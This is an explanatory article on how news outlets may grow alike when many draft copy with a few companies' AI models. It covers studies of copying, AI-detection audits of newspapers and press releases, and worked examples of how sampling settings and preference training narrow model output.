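# Editorial homogenization when many news outlets draft with a few AI models

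## What editorial homogenization is and how it is measured

Editorial homogenization happens when news outlets become more alike in the wording, sources, framing or viewpoint of their coverage of the same events. Media researchers studied it long before generative AI and traced it to news agencies, press releases, mergers and the habit of watching competitors. Language models, the software behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, may be a new cause. Many newsrooms now use them to draft or edit copy, and only a handful of companies make the large general-purpose models, called foundation models. Newsrooms get these models directly or through other firms' software, so reporters at rival papers may be entering their notes into the same system.

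Suppose three outlets cover a hospital's announcement that it will close its maternity ward in the autumn. A national daily writes about the hospital's budget and quotes the chief executive and a health economist. A public broadcaster focuses on the shortage of midwives and interviews their union. The town's newspaper sends a reporter to the ward, talks to two pregnant women and works out how long the drive to the next hospital takes at night.

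The three stories could become more alike in wording, with the same stock phrases, opening and paragraph order. They could also become more alike in sourcing while the prose stayed distinct, if every reporter quoted only the chief executive.

Framing is harder to see. Entman (1993) defined it as selecting some aspects of a perceived reality and making them more salient to promote a particular definition of a problem, explanation of its cause, moral judgment or remedy. The daily presents the closure as a money problem to be solved by savings, while the broadcaster presents it as a staffing problem to be solved by better pay. If all three outlets adopt the daily's frame, the midwives' pay will disappear from the coverage, even though nobody has argued against raising it.

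Viewpoint is the position a story or its speakers take, and it can vary within a shared frame. One paper might call the closure overdue and another might say the hospital should have cut managers instead, but both treat the ward as a budget question. Entman gave a real example from the American debate before the 1991 Gulf War. News coverage presented two remedies, war soon or sanctions with war likely later, and politicians argued over them in public. Coverage rarely mentioned negotiation between Iraq and Kuwait, because political elites had tacitly agreed not to argue for it. Someone counting opinions for and against immediate war would have found plenty of disagreement but missed how few options were being debated.

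### Diversity within one outlet and across several

Researchers more often write about the opposite quality, news diversity. Loecherbach, Moeller and colleagues (2020), in *The Unified Framework of Media Diversity*, reviewed 206 articles on the subject and found that barely more than half of the empirical ones defined the term. They cite a definition of diversity as heterogeneity of content "in terms of one or more specified characteristics", which requires researchers to name the characteristic. They also distinguish the people who speak in the news from the views those people express, since a story may quote five officials who all agree. Masini, Van Aelst and colleagues (2017), in *Measuring and Explaining the Diversity of Voices and Viewpoints in the News*, measured the two separately in coverage of immigration.

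Powers and Benson (2014), in *Is the Internet Homogenizing or Diversifying the News?*, use "internal pluralism" for the diversity within a single story or outlet and "external pluralism" for the range across a collection of outlets and the differences among them. Editorial homogenization is a loss of external pluralism, and it can happen while internal pluralism improves. If the daily, the broadcaster and the town paper each gave equal space to the hospital, the union and the mothers, each would be more balanced than before, but a reader of all three would learn little more than a reader of one. A drafting tool that reliably added the other side's case could have both effects.

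Good reporting produces some agreement. All three outlets should give the same closing date and the same number of births a year, and disagreement on these facts would make the market more diverse without benefiting anyone. Loecherbach and colleagues criticize the assumption that more diversity is always better, because the right amount depends on what one wants the news to do. If the aim is to mirror society, coverage should match the actual spread of opinion. If the aim is open deliberation, each position should get an equal hearing. A more critical school would give extra room to minority voices. Agreement on facts is also stronger evidence when the outlets checked them separately. Three papers that reprint one dispatch rely on a single check, so they all repeat any error in it.

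### Copying and imitation before language models

The most detailed measurement of sameness before AI comes from France. In *The Production of Information in an Online World*, Cagé, Hervé and Viaud (2017) collected about 2.55 million documents, comprising everything that 86 French outlets, including the news agency Agence France-Presse (AFP), put online in 2013, plus Reuters' French-language dispatches. An algorithm grouped the documents by event and kept events with more than ten documents from at least two outlets, which left 851,864 documents about 25,215 events. For each document, the researchers searched all earlier coverage of the same event for identical passages of at least 100 characters, and counted text with no match as original.

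Only 32.6% of the text passed that test. The median article was 14% original. Nearly 17% of articles contained almost nothing new, and nearly 22% were entirely new. Stories also spread quickly. In a quarter of cases, a second outlet published the news within just over four minutes, and in a tenth of cases it took under six seconds, partly because some sites posted AFP copy automatically.

Most of the copied text came from news agencies, whose subscribers pay to reuse it. Passages from other organizations made up 61% of the average article, but only 15.9% when agency text was excluded. Outlets therefore copied much less from competitors, but they seldom acknowledged it. Excluding agencies, only 3.4% of documents credited the competitor whose text they reproduced.

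The French figures have two limits. The analysis excluded two thirds of the documents, many of them from local papers, because they belonged to no qualifying event. The method also detects only exact copying, so Cagé and colleagues treat their copying rates as a lower bound. AI drafting makes the second limit more serious because a model can reword a dispatch in seconds, and the new version would count as original even though its facts, sources and framing all came from the agency.

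*News Selection by News Aggregators and Incentives for Newspapers to Invest*, a similar analysis of South Korea by Choi, Jeon and Oh, found a similar pattern. Across 937,549 articles that 52 newspapers published in 2015, average originality was about 28%. Most Koreans read news through two portals, Naver and Daum, which gave no advantage to the paper that broke a story. On average, the first article they picked about an event was roughly the eleventh to appear. French publishers had somewhat more reason to do their own reporting, since Cagé and colleagues found that a 50-percentage-point increase in an article's originality was associated with 40% more shares on Facebook.

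Press releases are another common source, and they often reach newspapers through the agencies. In *The Quality and Independence of British Journalism*, Lewis, Williams and colleagues traced domestic stories in leading British media to their origins. They judged that 60% of press stories and 34% of broadcast stories came wholly or mainly from agency copy or public relations material. They could show that public relations was the main or only origin of 19% of press stories, but thought the true share was higher because much of that material leaves no trace. The newspaper sample was 2,207 reports from four quality papers and the *Daily Mail*, according to *Four rumours and an explanation* (Lewis, Williams and Franklin, 2008). Workload is a likely reason for the dependence, since the number of national newspaper journalists had stayed fairly steady over twenty years while each came to produce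 about three times as much copy.

Shared control has a more direct effect. *Reusing the News* (Yanich and Bagozzi, 2025) compared transcripts from 861 American local television stations over three months in autumn 2019. It counted two stations as duplicates if at least half of their news text, excluding sport, weather and commercials, matched word for word, and found 96 such pairs in 84 of 210 television markets. Service agreements, which let one station control another without holding its licence, linked 52% of the pairs, so a list of owners would have missed much of the duplication. But concentration does not necessarily make the news worse in other respects. *Fewer newspaper owners lead to higher news quality* (JIBS, 2025), a Swedish business school's account of a study of over two million articles in 108 newspapers, reports that quality rose gradually between 2014 and 2022.

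Newsrooms with no common owner also imitate each other. The communication scholar Pablo Boczkowski and a co-author measured how much Argentina's leading newspapers overlapped in the stories they chose in a news cycle, which is narrower than homogenization as defined here. The print papers' choices overlapped more once their websites began to publish breaking news during the day, and the websites grew more alike as each day went on. Boczkowski also observed how this happened inside *Clarín* and *La Nación*, where missing a competitor's story was risky but repeating it was not. According to Nieman Lab's *The news we get is McDonald’s* (2010), the papers had created a job, the "cablera", for someone who sat in the middle of the newsroom, watched rival sites, radio transcripts and agency feeds, and messaged updates to reporters expected to produce six to eight stories a day.

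Powers and Benson found little evidence that news was more uniform online than in print. They compared print front pages with home pages at three leading papers each in the United States, Denmark and France, using material from the months before the 2008 financial crisis. The American papers differed more from each other online, perhaps because the web had put formerly regional titles into national competition. The study compared genres, authors and topics but not framing or viewpoint, so its result and the Argentine one can both be right.

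AI drafting could therefore make newspapers more or less alike, depending on what it replaces. A newspaper that stops interviewing local people and has a model write from a press release will probably become more like other newspapers. One that used to reprint AFP stories word for word may become less like them, at least in wording, if a model now rewrites those stories.

### How a language model drafts a story

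A reporter who drafts with a model usually pastes in interview notes, a press release or a dispatch and adds an instruction, such as "Write 400 words for local readers, with the closing date in the first sentence." The software joins these into one text and splits it into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. The model then calculates the probability that each token in its vocabulary comes next. The software picks one, adds it to the end of the text and repeats the process until it picks a token that marks the end of the draft.

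A setting called temperature controls how strongly the software favours the most likely next word. Suppose a draft so far reads "The hospital will close its maternity", and the model gives "ward" a probability of 0.6, "unit" 0.3 and "wing" 0.1. At a temperature of 1, the software picks each word with those probabilities. At 0.5, it squares each probability and rescales the results to add up to 1, so "ward" rises to 0.78 while "unit" drops to 0.20 and "wing" to 0.02. At a temperature close to zero, it picks "ward" almost every time.

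Larger editorial choices result from the same process. Once the opening sentence mentions the hospital's deficit, later sentences are more likely to be about money, so the opening may largely determine the story's frame. Many recent models write a plan before drafting, but they also produce the plan token by token.

The probabilities come from training. A base model has only learned to predict the text in an enormous collection, and can continue a news story in any of the many styles found there. The provider then turns it into an assistant through post-training, which uses sample answers and people's judgments about which of two answers is better. Post-training makes the kind of writing those people preferred more likely, and may narrow the range of what the model writes.

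Providers also supply default instructions, which the model receives before anything the reporter types. These may cover tone, layout or how to handle political disputes. A newsroom software company can add its own instructions, and a publisher can add its style guide. Two rival reporters may therefore type quite different requests and still share the model, its post-training and most of these instructions. The differences between their drafts then have to come from their notes, what their newsrooms added, and later editing.

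### Scoring how alike stories are

To compare stories by the thousand, researchers convert each one into a list of numbers and compare the lists. The simplest list counts words. Here are invented counts of three words in the hospital stories:

| Story | "cost" | "staff" | "mothers" |
|---|---|---|---|
| A (national daily) | 2 | 1 | 0 |
| B (broadcaster) | 1 | 2 | 0 |
| C (town paper) | 0 | 1 | 2 |

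Each row can be treated as an arrow in a space with three directions, one per word. Cosine similarity measures how closely two arrows point in the same direction. To calculate it, one multiplies the two stories' counts for each word, adds the products, and divides the total by the product of the two arrows' lengths. An arrow's length is the square root of the sum of its squared counts. Here that is √5 for all three stories, so the divisor is 5 for every pair.

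- A and B: (2×1 + 1×2 + 0×0) / 5 = 0.8
- A and C: (2×0 + 1×1 + 0×2) / 5 = 0.2
- B and C: (1×0 + 2×1 + 0×2) / 5 = 0.4

The mean of the three similarities is 0.47. Suppose the town paper starts drafting with a model and its counts change to (1, 2, 1). Its similarity to the daily rises to 0.73 and to the broadcaster to 0.91, which raises the market's mean to 0.81. Homogenization would appear on this measure as a similar rise across many events.

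Real studies use longer lists. Cagé and colleagues gave more weight to words that were rare in the whole collection, then used cosine similarity to group their articles into events. Newer work tends to use embeddings, which are lists of numbers that a neural network assigns to texts so that passages with similar meanings get similar lists. The table's method treats "ward" and "unit" as unrelated, but their embeddings are close together. Comparisons should include only stories about the same event, because otherwise the score mostly reflects which topics each outlet chose to cover.

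The mean can hide differences between pairs of outlets. Three pairs that each score 0.5 have the same mean as one pair at 1 and two at 0.25, but in the second market two outlets may be printing the same text. Cosine similarity also ignores length, so a story with counts of (4, 2, 0) scores 1 against one with counts of (2, 1, 0), even though it is twice as long.

Similarity measures are weakest at capturing viewpoint. "The closure will save lives" and "The closure will cost lives" contradict each other, but they share four words out of five and score 0.8 on word counts. Conversely, one columnist may write that shutting the ward is a sensible economy, and another that nobody should mourn a unit that drains the hospital's budget. The two score low because they have almost no words in common, yet they share a frame and a verdict. Embeddings handle such paraphrases better, but they combine topic,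 meaning and style into a single number, so a change in that number does not show which of them changed. A lower score can even come from a model's own distinctive style, as it partly did in Johansen and Baumann's (2025) simulation of a Danish news market, *Autonomous AI imitators increase diversity in homogeneous information ecosystems*.

To test for convergence in sources, framing or viewpoint, researchers can list who gets quoted and record each speaker's position, or have trained readers note the problem, cause, judgment and remedy in every story. This work is slow, and shortcuts can mislead. Entman warned against simply counting positive and negative statements, because a story may include scattered facts from the other side without changing its dominant frame.

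## How much news is drafted with AI, and on whose models

AI drafting can make outlets more alike only if they publish a fair amount of AI-drafted text. For a few companies' models to be the cause, that text must also come from those models. Researchers have measured in some detail how much AI-drafted text outlets publish, but they know much less about which models produced it.

The largest count is in *AI use in American newspapers is widespread, uneven, and rarely disclosed* (2025). Russell, Karpinska and colleagues ran an AI detector on 186,507 articles that 1,528 American newspapers published online between 15 June and 15 September 2025. The detector flagged 9.1% of them, 5.2% as AI-generated and 3.9% as a mixture of human and AI writing.

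The team built its sample from a list of 6,175 newspaper websites, keeping those that were reachable and had an active feed of new articles. About twice a week they downloaded up to 50 recent articles from each. For some national titles, including the *Washington Post* and the *Wall Street Journal*, they used a commercial archive instead. Print-only papers and most sites without a feed are missing, so the 9.1% describes these newspapers' online output and not everything Americans read.

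### How the detector labels an article

The detector, Pangram, is a neural network that sorts text by writing style. Its maker, also called Pangram, compares this to drawing a map that places authors with similar styles close together and human and AI writing in separate clusters. The software divides a long article into segments, estimates the probability that AI wrote each one, and combines the results into an overall score and a label.

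Russell and colleagues merged Pangram's labels into three categories. They counted "Human" and "Unlikely AI" as human-written, "Highly Likely AI" and "AI" as AI-generated, and everything in between, including "Possibly AI", as mixed. A mixed article may therefore have some paragraphs by a reporter and others by a model, or the detector's result may have been inconclusive.

The label also doesn't show what the model did. A story could be labeled mixed because a reporter had a model redo the ending, rewrote half of a model's full draft, or pasted in two paragraphs from an AI-written press release. The AI-generated label is similarly ambiguous. Pangram says the top category in a later version of its detector can include human text that a model has heavily rewritten. A model that polishes a finished story mostly affects its wording, but one that drafts from notes may also affect the opening and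 the frame.

The detector rarely flags human writing as AI-written. The company puts its false positive rate on human-written news at 0.001%, and Russell and colleagues cite a separate test by Jabarian and Imas that found 0.08%. They also ran the detector on 5,029 opinion pieces from before December 2022, when almost nobody had a chatbot to write with, and it flagged five (0.10%). Even at that rate, fewer than 200 of the 17,059 articles it flagged in the main sample would be false positives.

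Those opinion pieces came from three national papers, but most of the flagged news came from much smaller ones. For a second check, closer to local reporting, the team collected 20,132 articles by ten reporters who had each published at least three flagged stories in the summer of 2025. The flagged share was about zero before ChatGPT, then rose to 15.7% in 2023, 36.1% in 2024 and 40.4% in 2025. These ten are heavy users and do not represent reporters in general, but the detector evidently did not misclassify their natural style as AI-written.

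A rival detector, GPTZero, flagged only 10 of 500 articles that Pangram had labelled human, but it classified 108 of another 500 that Pangram had labelled AI as human. If all 108 were human-written, the AI-generated share of the news sample would fall from 5.2% to about 4.1%. Given Pangram's low false-positive rates, it seems more likely that many were AI-generated and GPTZero missed them.

Pangram's founders, Bradley Emi and Max Spero, co-authored the audit, and their company benefits if people believe that AI text is common and that its product can detect it. The best reassurance is that other companies' models now give similar results. *Frontier models need only one text* (Desai, Bölöni-Turgut and colleagues, 2026) compared a later version, Pangram 4.1, with general-purpose language models simply asked whether a person or an AI had written a text. Pangram flagged none of 9,687 human-written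 English documents and caught about 97% of fully AI-written ones. Google's Gemini 4 Carbon did almost as well. On 1,000 recent news articles, the leading models agreed with Pangram 93–98% of the time. Emi also co-authored this study, but Pangram did not make the general-purpose models.

The 9.1% probably leaves out a lot of light editing. Desai and colleagues explain that Pangram 4.1 labels a text as AI-assisted only once the AI's changes pass a threshold. The audit used an older version, which may also have missed stories in which a model had tidied a few sentences.

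### Which newspapers publish it

The average hides large differences between groups of articles.

| Articles in the news sample | Share flagged as mixed or AI-generated |
|---|---|
| Papers with circulation above 100,000 | 1.7% |
| Papers with circulation below 100,000 | 9.3% |
| Weather | 27.7% |
| Science and technology | 16.1% |
| Health | 11.7% |
| Crime, law and justice | 5.2% |
| Conflict and war | 4.3% |
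| Boone Newsmedia and CherryRoad Media (owners) | over 15% each |
| Hearst and Nash Holdings (owners) | under 1% each |
| In English | 8.0% |
| In other languages | 31.0% |

Small papers seem to use AI more than large ones, but the difference is uncertain. When Russell and colleagues gave each paper equal weight, the average AI share was 8.5% at smaller papers and 5.0% at larger ones. The medians were 2.9% and 1.8%, and a rank-based test found no significant difference. A minority of small papers use AI very heavily, while many use little or none. The comparison also includes only 24 large papers and relies on print circulation figures, mostly from 2019, that were available for about half the titles. Still, *Echoes of automation*, an earlier study by Ansari and colleagues of over 40,000 news articles, also suggests greater use at smaller outlets. *Government AI Use as a Monitoring Primitive*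 (2026) summarizes what appears to be that study as finding the fastest adoption at local and college outlets.

Owners differ in what they use AI for. The detector flagged 81% of weather stories at Advance Publications, which owns several large regional news sites. At Boone, it flagged 67.7% of science and technology stories and 55.7% of lifestyle stories. At CherryRoad, it flagged 37.8% of sports stories. If a chain chooses one tool for all its papers, their copy may become more alike even where each newsroom does its own reporting.

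Automated forecasts account for little of the total, since weather articles made up less than 1% of the sample and only about one in forty flagged articles. The topic figures are approximate because a language model assigned the topics, and it agreed with human readers 77% of the time.

About 80% of the flagged articles in languages other than English are Spanish-language reporting from the United States. The detector may mistake some machine translations of English stories for AI drafts, but a test by Russell and colleagues suggests that such errors are too rare to produce a rate of 31%. They had a language model translate 300 English articles into 12 languages. On average, translation made the detector less likely to flag an article, and only 4 of the 100 human-written articles were newly flagged in Spanish. Other translation software might give different results.

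### Opinion pages and shared copy

AI text was more common in opinion than in news at the three national papers the team studied most closely. In the summer of 2025, the detector flagged 4.56% of opinion pieces at the *New York Times*, the *Washington Post* and the *Wall Street Journal*, compared with 0.71% of their other articles. The gap was widest at the *Post* (5.51% vs. 0.55%) and narrowest at the *Times* (2.94% vs. 1.80%). Across all 44,803 opinion pieces the team collected, the flagged share rose from 0.1% in 2022 to 3.4% in 2025.

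Most of the flagged opinion writers were occasional contributors, including politicians, executives and scientists. Veteran columnists had almost no flagged work. A newspaper can therefore keep its own reporters from using chatbots and still publish AI-assisted arguments by outsiders. About 86% of the flagged opinion pieces were mixed, so many of these contributors may have used a model only to help express views they already held.

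Russell and colleagues grouped articles by cosine similarity and found 16,580 that closely resembled at least one other, many of them Associated Press stories. The detector labelled 3.1% of near-exact copies (similarity of at least 0.95) as AI-generated, compared with 14.3% of looser matches (0.85 to 0.95). Some newspapers may be using models to reword shared material, which would disguise the copying. But templates or articles drafted separately from the same press release could produce the same pattern, and the team did not trace how the matching articles were produced.

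### Disclosure and newsroom rules

Readers seldom learn that a model helped write a story. Russell and colleagues checked 200 flagged articles, each from a different newspaper, and found that seven (3.5%) disclosed AI use. In the abstract of the conference version, published in July 2026, they report a smaller check that found five disclosures in 100 articles.

PennLive, an Advance site, is one of the exceptions. Tobitt (2025), in *Study claims 9% of US newspaper articles at least partly AI generated*, quotes a PennLive weather story that ends with a note that "Generative AI was used to produce an initial draft of this story" and that staff reviewed and edited it. Readers learn much more from this note than they could from a mixed label, because it separates the model's draft from the editors' work.

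Editors also have practical reasons to keep track of AI use. Russell and colleagues checked 100 AI-generated and 100 human-written articles by hand and found at least one false or unsupported claim in 41 of the AI-generated articles and five of the human-written ones. One article celebrating a newspaper's own history said the paper came out in print five days a week, when it came out two days a week.

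The team found no public AI policy at 186 of the 200 newspapers. Twelve allowed AI under stated conditions, and two prohibited it: the *New York Post* and the *Michigan Daily*, a student paper whose policy lets editors fire staff for using generative AI to produce content. The sample contained only flagged articles, so both papers had published at least one. A flag does not prove that anyone broke the rules, because the AI text could have come from a contributor or from a statement quoted in the story.

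Other newsrooms allow AI for some tasks and forbid it for others. In February 2025, Semafor reported that the *New York Times* let staff use AI to suggest headlines, summaries and edits, but told them not to use it to draft or significantly revise an article. Such a rule may be hard to enforce. Ruberry (2026) reports in *Textual sleuths fight AI slop with Pangram* that people have credited Pangram, an AI detector, with exposing AI use at both the *Times* and the *Wall Street Journal*.

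*AI is reshaping newsrooms, but not in the same way* (Bucy and Jalalian Ebrahimi, 2026) describes three more approaches. Reuters automates parts of its financial reporting to publish faster, and journalists verify AI-generated content before publication. The BBC uses AI for summaries, editing and translation, with compulsory human review and labels for the audience. The *Guardian* limits AI to support work such as transcribing interviews and analysing documents. A model is more likely to affect published wording at Reuters or the BBC than at the *Guardian*, where it may mainly influence which documents a reporter notices.

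### Evidence from outside the United States

The American figures may not hold elsewhere. *From Perceptions to Evidence* (2026), an audit of Turkish news, sampled 300 articles a year from 2023 to January 2026 and estimated that ChatGPT had rewritten or revised about 2.5%. It used a detector that its researchers had trained to recognize such articles. The human-written share was highest at a pro-opposition outlet and lowest at a pro-government newspaper.

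With 300 articles a year, 2.5% is seven or eight articles, so the differences between outlets could be due to chance. The researchers found no clear trend, whereas AI use in American opinion pages rose steeply. Turkish newsrooms may have adopted AI slowly, but a detector that wrongly flagged one in forty human-written articles would also show a steady rate of about 2.5%.

Surveys can find uses that detectors miss. Russell and colleagues cite a Thomson Reuters Foundation survey by Damian Radcliffe (2025) of more than 200 journalists in over 70 countries, mostly in the global South and emerging economies. Over half used AI to edit their work, and about a third used it to generate text. Because the survey counts journalists and the audits count articles, a journalist who has a model draft one story a month counts as a user in the survey but adds only one article to an audit.

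Newspapers do not seem to have been more cautious about AI than the rest of the web. *How Much of the Internet Is Written With AI?* (Chavda, 2026), a Pew Research Center study, found significant signs of AI authorship in 10% of 10,000 English-language webpages collected in July 2026, using an open version of the Pangram detector. American newspapers had reached almost the same level a year earlier, although the two studies used different versions of the detector and the web sample covered every kind of page.

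### AI text that arrives in press releases

A newspaper can publish AI-written text even if none of its journalists use a model. If a hospital has a chatbot write the announcement that its maternity ward will close, every paper that copies a paragraph prints the same model's prose. Lewis and colleagues found that British papers already took many stories from public relations material before chatbots.

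Companies have quickly adopted AI for writing press releases. *Nearly 50% of press releases are now AI-written* (Aerts, 2026) covers 178,672 English-language releases from a year of PR Newswire, the largest American distributor. Pangram's AI detector found some AI-generated text in 34% of them, and the weekly share rose from 22% in August 2025 to a peak of 48% in June 2026. Aerts wrote the report for Pangram, which sells the detector.

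Only a quarter of the flagged releases were fully AI-generated. The rest were mixed, so "AI-written" is too strong a description for many of them. The median flagged release was 52% AI text, but most had either a little AI text or almost nothing else. AI text appeared in 64% of advertising releases, the highest rate, and in 25% of banking and financial services releases. One marketing firm, HelloNation, issued 2,265 releases in the sample, and the detector labelled all but one of them mixed or fully AI-generated.

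Small businesses appear to rely on AI more than large ones. Press releases on two cheaper distributors, PRWeb and Newswire.com, used AI at nearly double PR Newswire's rate. Local newspapers may be particularly exposed to AI-drafted text, since they cover small businesses and often have few reporters to rewrite what those businesses send them.

Some AI-generated text seems to reach the news through quotations. Russell and colleagues ran the detector separately on long quotes in 30,462 articles, and it classed at least one quote as AI-generated in 1,376 of them. About seven in ten of those 1,376 articles were otherwise human-written. One story in the *Calexico Chronicle*, for example, was human-written but quoted a statement about school grounds that the detector attributed to AI. The reporter probably received the statement in writing and had no reason to suspect a chatbot.

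The Pangram report spread much as a press release does. *In June, nearly 50% of press releases were written with AI* (2026) appeared in mid-September on the site of KESQ, a Californian television station, under the name of Stacker, a company that supplies articles to publishers. Aerts's version appeared in November on The Media Copilot, a trade site, with the same opening sentences. Both articles give Pangram's account of its own data.

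Neither Aerts nor Russell and colleagues traced individual press releases into newspapers, so they cannot say how much of the 9.1% began as public relations material. Several outlets could print the same AI-written release even if each used a different model, or none, for its own drafting.

### Which companies' models newsrooms use

Many public agreements between publishers and AI companies cover how the AI company can use the publisher's journalism, not which models its reporters use to write. Agence France-Presse agreed in January 2025 to let the French AI company Mistral use its stories in chatbot answers. That month, the Associated Press agreed to supply news to Google's Gemini chatbot. In May 2025, the *New York Times* licensed its journalism to Amazon for use in products such as the Alexa voice assistant and for training Amazon's models.

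Other agreements bring technology into the newsroom. Under a 2023 deal, OpenAI licensed part of the Associated Press's text archive and gave the agency access to its technology and expertise. In February 2025, the *Guardian*'s owner agreed to let ChatGPT draw on the paper's journalism and said it would introduce a business version of ChatGPT for its staff. In 2024, Microsoft sponsored a Semafor news feed whose journalists used Microsoft and OpenAI tools to search for sources.

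These deals do not show that a model drafts the news. The Associated Press said in 2023 that it was not using generative AI in its stories, and the *Guardian* uses AI only for support tasks, according to Bucy and Jalalian Ebrahimi. A list of deals would also miss a reporter who uses a personal chatbot account, or a small paper whose editing software has a built-in model. The software company may have chosen that model, and could replace it without the paper's readers or even its reporters noticing. An assistant's newspaper branding can also obscure who supplies its model.

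Lawsuits are also a poor guide to whether a publisher uses AI, or whose models it uses. The *New York Times* sued OpenAI and Microsoft in December 2023, but Semafor reported in 2025 that the paper's approved tools included Google products and, with the legal department's permission, OpenAI's API. Russell and colleagues note that Advance was suing Cohere, a Canadian AI provider, while its papers were publishing AI-generated articles.

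The audit by Russell and colleagues does not show how much of the AI writing came from OpenAI, Google, Anthropic or any other provider, because its labels only separate human from AI writing. The 9.1% could therefore come mostly from one supplier or from several of similar size, and these would have different consequences if the companies' models write differently.

Software can sometimes recognize the provider from the text. *Announcing AI Identification* (Emi, 2025) introduced a separate Pangram model for telling language models apart. Desai and colleagues later tested whether leading general-purpose models could do this without a list of candidates, using stories, opinion pieces and news articles written by 34 models from 11 companies. Each model wrote its news articles from the topics and lengths of real ones. Claude Opus 5.5 named the right company for about 98% of all the texts by Anthropic,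 Google and OpenAI models.

This would be harder to apply to published news, because the test texts came straight from a model, while a newspaper story may combine a reporter's notes, a model's draft, an editor's changes and quotations that someone else wrote with AI. Claude Opus 5.5 named the right company for only 20% of texts from the other eight providers, and it attributed nearly all the texts by Kimi K3, a Chinese model, to Anthropic's Claude. An audit that relied on Opus 5.5 would probably exaggerate how much news is drafted with the largest American companies' models.

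## Why one model writes similar drafts

A model picks each word partly at random, so two newspapers that use the same one can get different stories. How much the stories differ depends on how widely the model spreads probability across possible words, and sometimes it puts nearly all of it on a few. *Verbalized Sampling* (Zhang, Yu and colleagues, 2025) includes three short stories that a model wrote from the opening words "Without a goodbye". In all three, a woman called Elara vanishes and her side of the bed is cold.

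*Generative Monoculture in Large Language Models* (Wu, Black and Chandrasekaran, 2024) uses the term "generative monoculture" for cases where a model's output for a task varies less, in some chosen respect, than the human writing it learned from. This narrowing can be an improvement. In the paper's programming tests, the models' solutions resembled each other far more than human solutions did, but were more than twice as likely to be correct.

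### Likely words and sampling settings

Sourati, Ziabari and Dehghani (2025) argue in *The Homogenizing Effect of Large Language Models on Human Expression and Thought* that a system trained to predict the next word favours common phrasing over unusual phrasing. It also inherits the imbalances of its training text, which contains more from some languages and cultures than from others.

A model that gives a phrase a probability of 0.1 will write it about one time in ten if the software samples from the full probabilities. A low temperature setting makes rare phrases rarer, and another setting, top-p, can remove them completely. With top-p, the software ranks the possible next words, keeps the smallest group whose probabilities add up to at least p, and discards the rest.

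In the earlier example, "ward" has a probability of 0.6, "unit" 0.3 and "wing" 0.1. With p set to 0.8, the software keeps only "ward" and "unit", so "wing" can never appear. If a draft contained twenty independent choices like this one, full sampling would produce at least one of the rarest options 88% of the time, while sampling with the cut would never produce any.

Looser sampling settings can make drafts more varied, but only up to a point. Wu and colleagues raised the temperature of the chatbot model Llama-2-chat to 1.5 and removed the top-p cutoff. Only about half of the resulting book reviews were coherent enough to use.

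The same experiment suggests that prediction is not the main cause. The researchers took 742 books from Goodreads, with ten human reviews of each, and had several models write up to ten reviews of the same books. A classifier scored each review as positive or negative. The table gives the share of books whose average score was above 0.95, where 1 means every review was favourable.

| Who wrote the reviews | Books with almost unanimous praise |
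|---|---|
| Goodreads users | 2.8% |
| Llama 2, base model | 5.9% |
| Vicuna (Llama 2 further trained on sample answers) | 44.7% |
| Llama-2-chat (also trained on human preferences) | 82.1% |
| GPT-4 | 100% |

The base version of Llama 2 produced opinions about books that differed from one another nearly as often as human readers' opinions did. The post-trained versions produced positive opinions of almost every book. These models are now old, and sentiment is only one characteristic, but all three versions share the same base, so the large differences between them must come from later training.

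### How preference training concentrates the output

In preference training, raters pick the answer they prefer from each pair, and the provider uses their choices to train a second model that gives any answer a score, called a reward. The provider then adjusts the language model to make high-reward answers more likely.

Without a restraint, the model could drift into strange text that happens to score well. The usual method therefore maximizes the average reward minus a penalty for moving away from the starting model's probabilities. A number called β (beta) sets the size of the penalty. The best possible solution to this problem has a simple form:

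new probability ∝ old probability × exp(reward / β)

The symbol ∝ means "proportional to", so the last step is to rescale the results to add up to 1. A small β means a weak penalty, which lets the rewards change the probabilities a lot.

Suppose a model has three possible leads for the maternity ward story. It can open with the hospital's deficit (old probability 0.5), the shortage of midwives (0.3) or the night drive to the next hospital (0.2). Raters like all three but slightly prefer the first, so the rewards are 1.0, 0.8 and 0.5. With β at 0.25, the multipliers are exp(4) = 54.6, exp(3.2) = 24.5 and exp(2) = 7.4. Multiplying by the old probabilities gives 27.3, 7.4 and 1.5, and dividing each by their total gives the new probabilities.

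| Lead | Before | After, β = 1 | After, β = 0.25 | After, β = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deficit | 0.50 | 0.58 | 0.76 | 0.92 |
| Midwives | 0.30 | 0.28 | 0.20 | 0.07 |
| Night drive | 0.20 | 0.14 | 0.04 | under 0.01 |
| Chance that two drafts share a lead | 0.38 | 0.43 | 0.61 | 0.86 |

Each number in the last row is the sum of the squared probabilities in its column, because two independent drafts match if both choose the deficit, both choose the midwives or both choose the drive.

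Preference training affects the least likely lead most. If ten newspapers each asked the original model for one draft, there would be an 11% chance that none opened with the night drive. After training with β at 0.25, that chance rises to about 66%, even though raters liked this lead only slightly less than the others.

Real training approximates this solution, and providers don't all use the same method. But the formula still explains how a mild average preference can become a strong tendency in a model's writing.

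### Raters' taste for familiar text

In the example, raters preferred the deficit lead on its merits. Zhang and colleagues argue that raters also favour text simply because it is familiar. Psychologists have long found that people like what they have seen before and tend to believe what is easy to read.

To test this, the researchers used HelpSteer, a public collection of rated chatbot answers. They formed 6,874 pairs in which both answers responded to the same request and raters had judged them equally correct. They then used two base models to measure how probable each answer was. The more probable answer in a pair tended to be rated more helpful. The estimated weight of familiarity, α, was 0.57 with one base model and 0.65 with the other, both clearly above zero.

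Some of what Zhang and colleagues count as a preference for familiar text could instead be a reasonable preference for good writing. Two equally correct answers can differ in clarity or completeness, and a base model may assign a higher probability to the well-organized one. Either preference would have about the same effect on the variety of the output.

If the reward includes α times the logarithm of the old probability, the formula becomes:

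new probability ∝ (old probability)^(1 + α/β) × exp(reward on merit / β)

Suppose raters consider the three leads equal in merit, and α and β are both 0.25. The exponent is then 2, so training squares the old probabilities and rescales them to 0.66, 0.24 and 0.11. The chance that two drafts use the same lead rises from 0.38 to 0.50. Setting the temperature to 0.5 would have the same effect on a single choice, but here the provider has built the change into the model, so a newsroom that leaves the temperature at 1 still gets it.

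### Which stage of training narrows the output

Much of the loss of variety happens before preference training starts, so raters' taste can't explain all of it. Zhang and colleagues followed one model, Tulu 3, through its training and had each version continue poems. They scored variety as one minus the average cosine similarity of the poems. The score was 45% for the base model, 21% after training on sample answers, and 11% after preference training.

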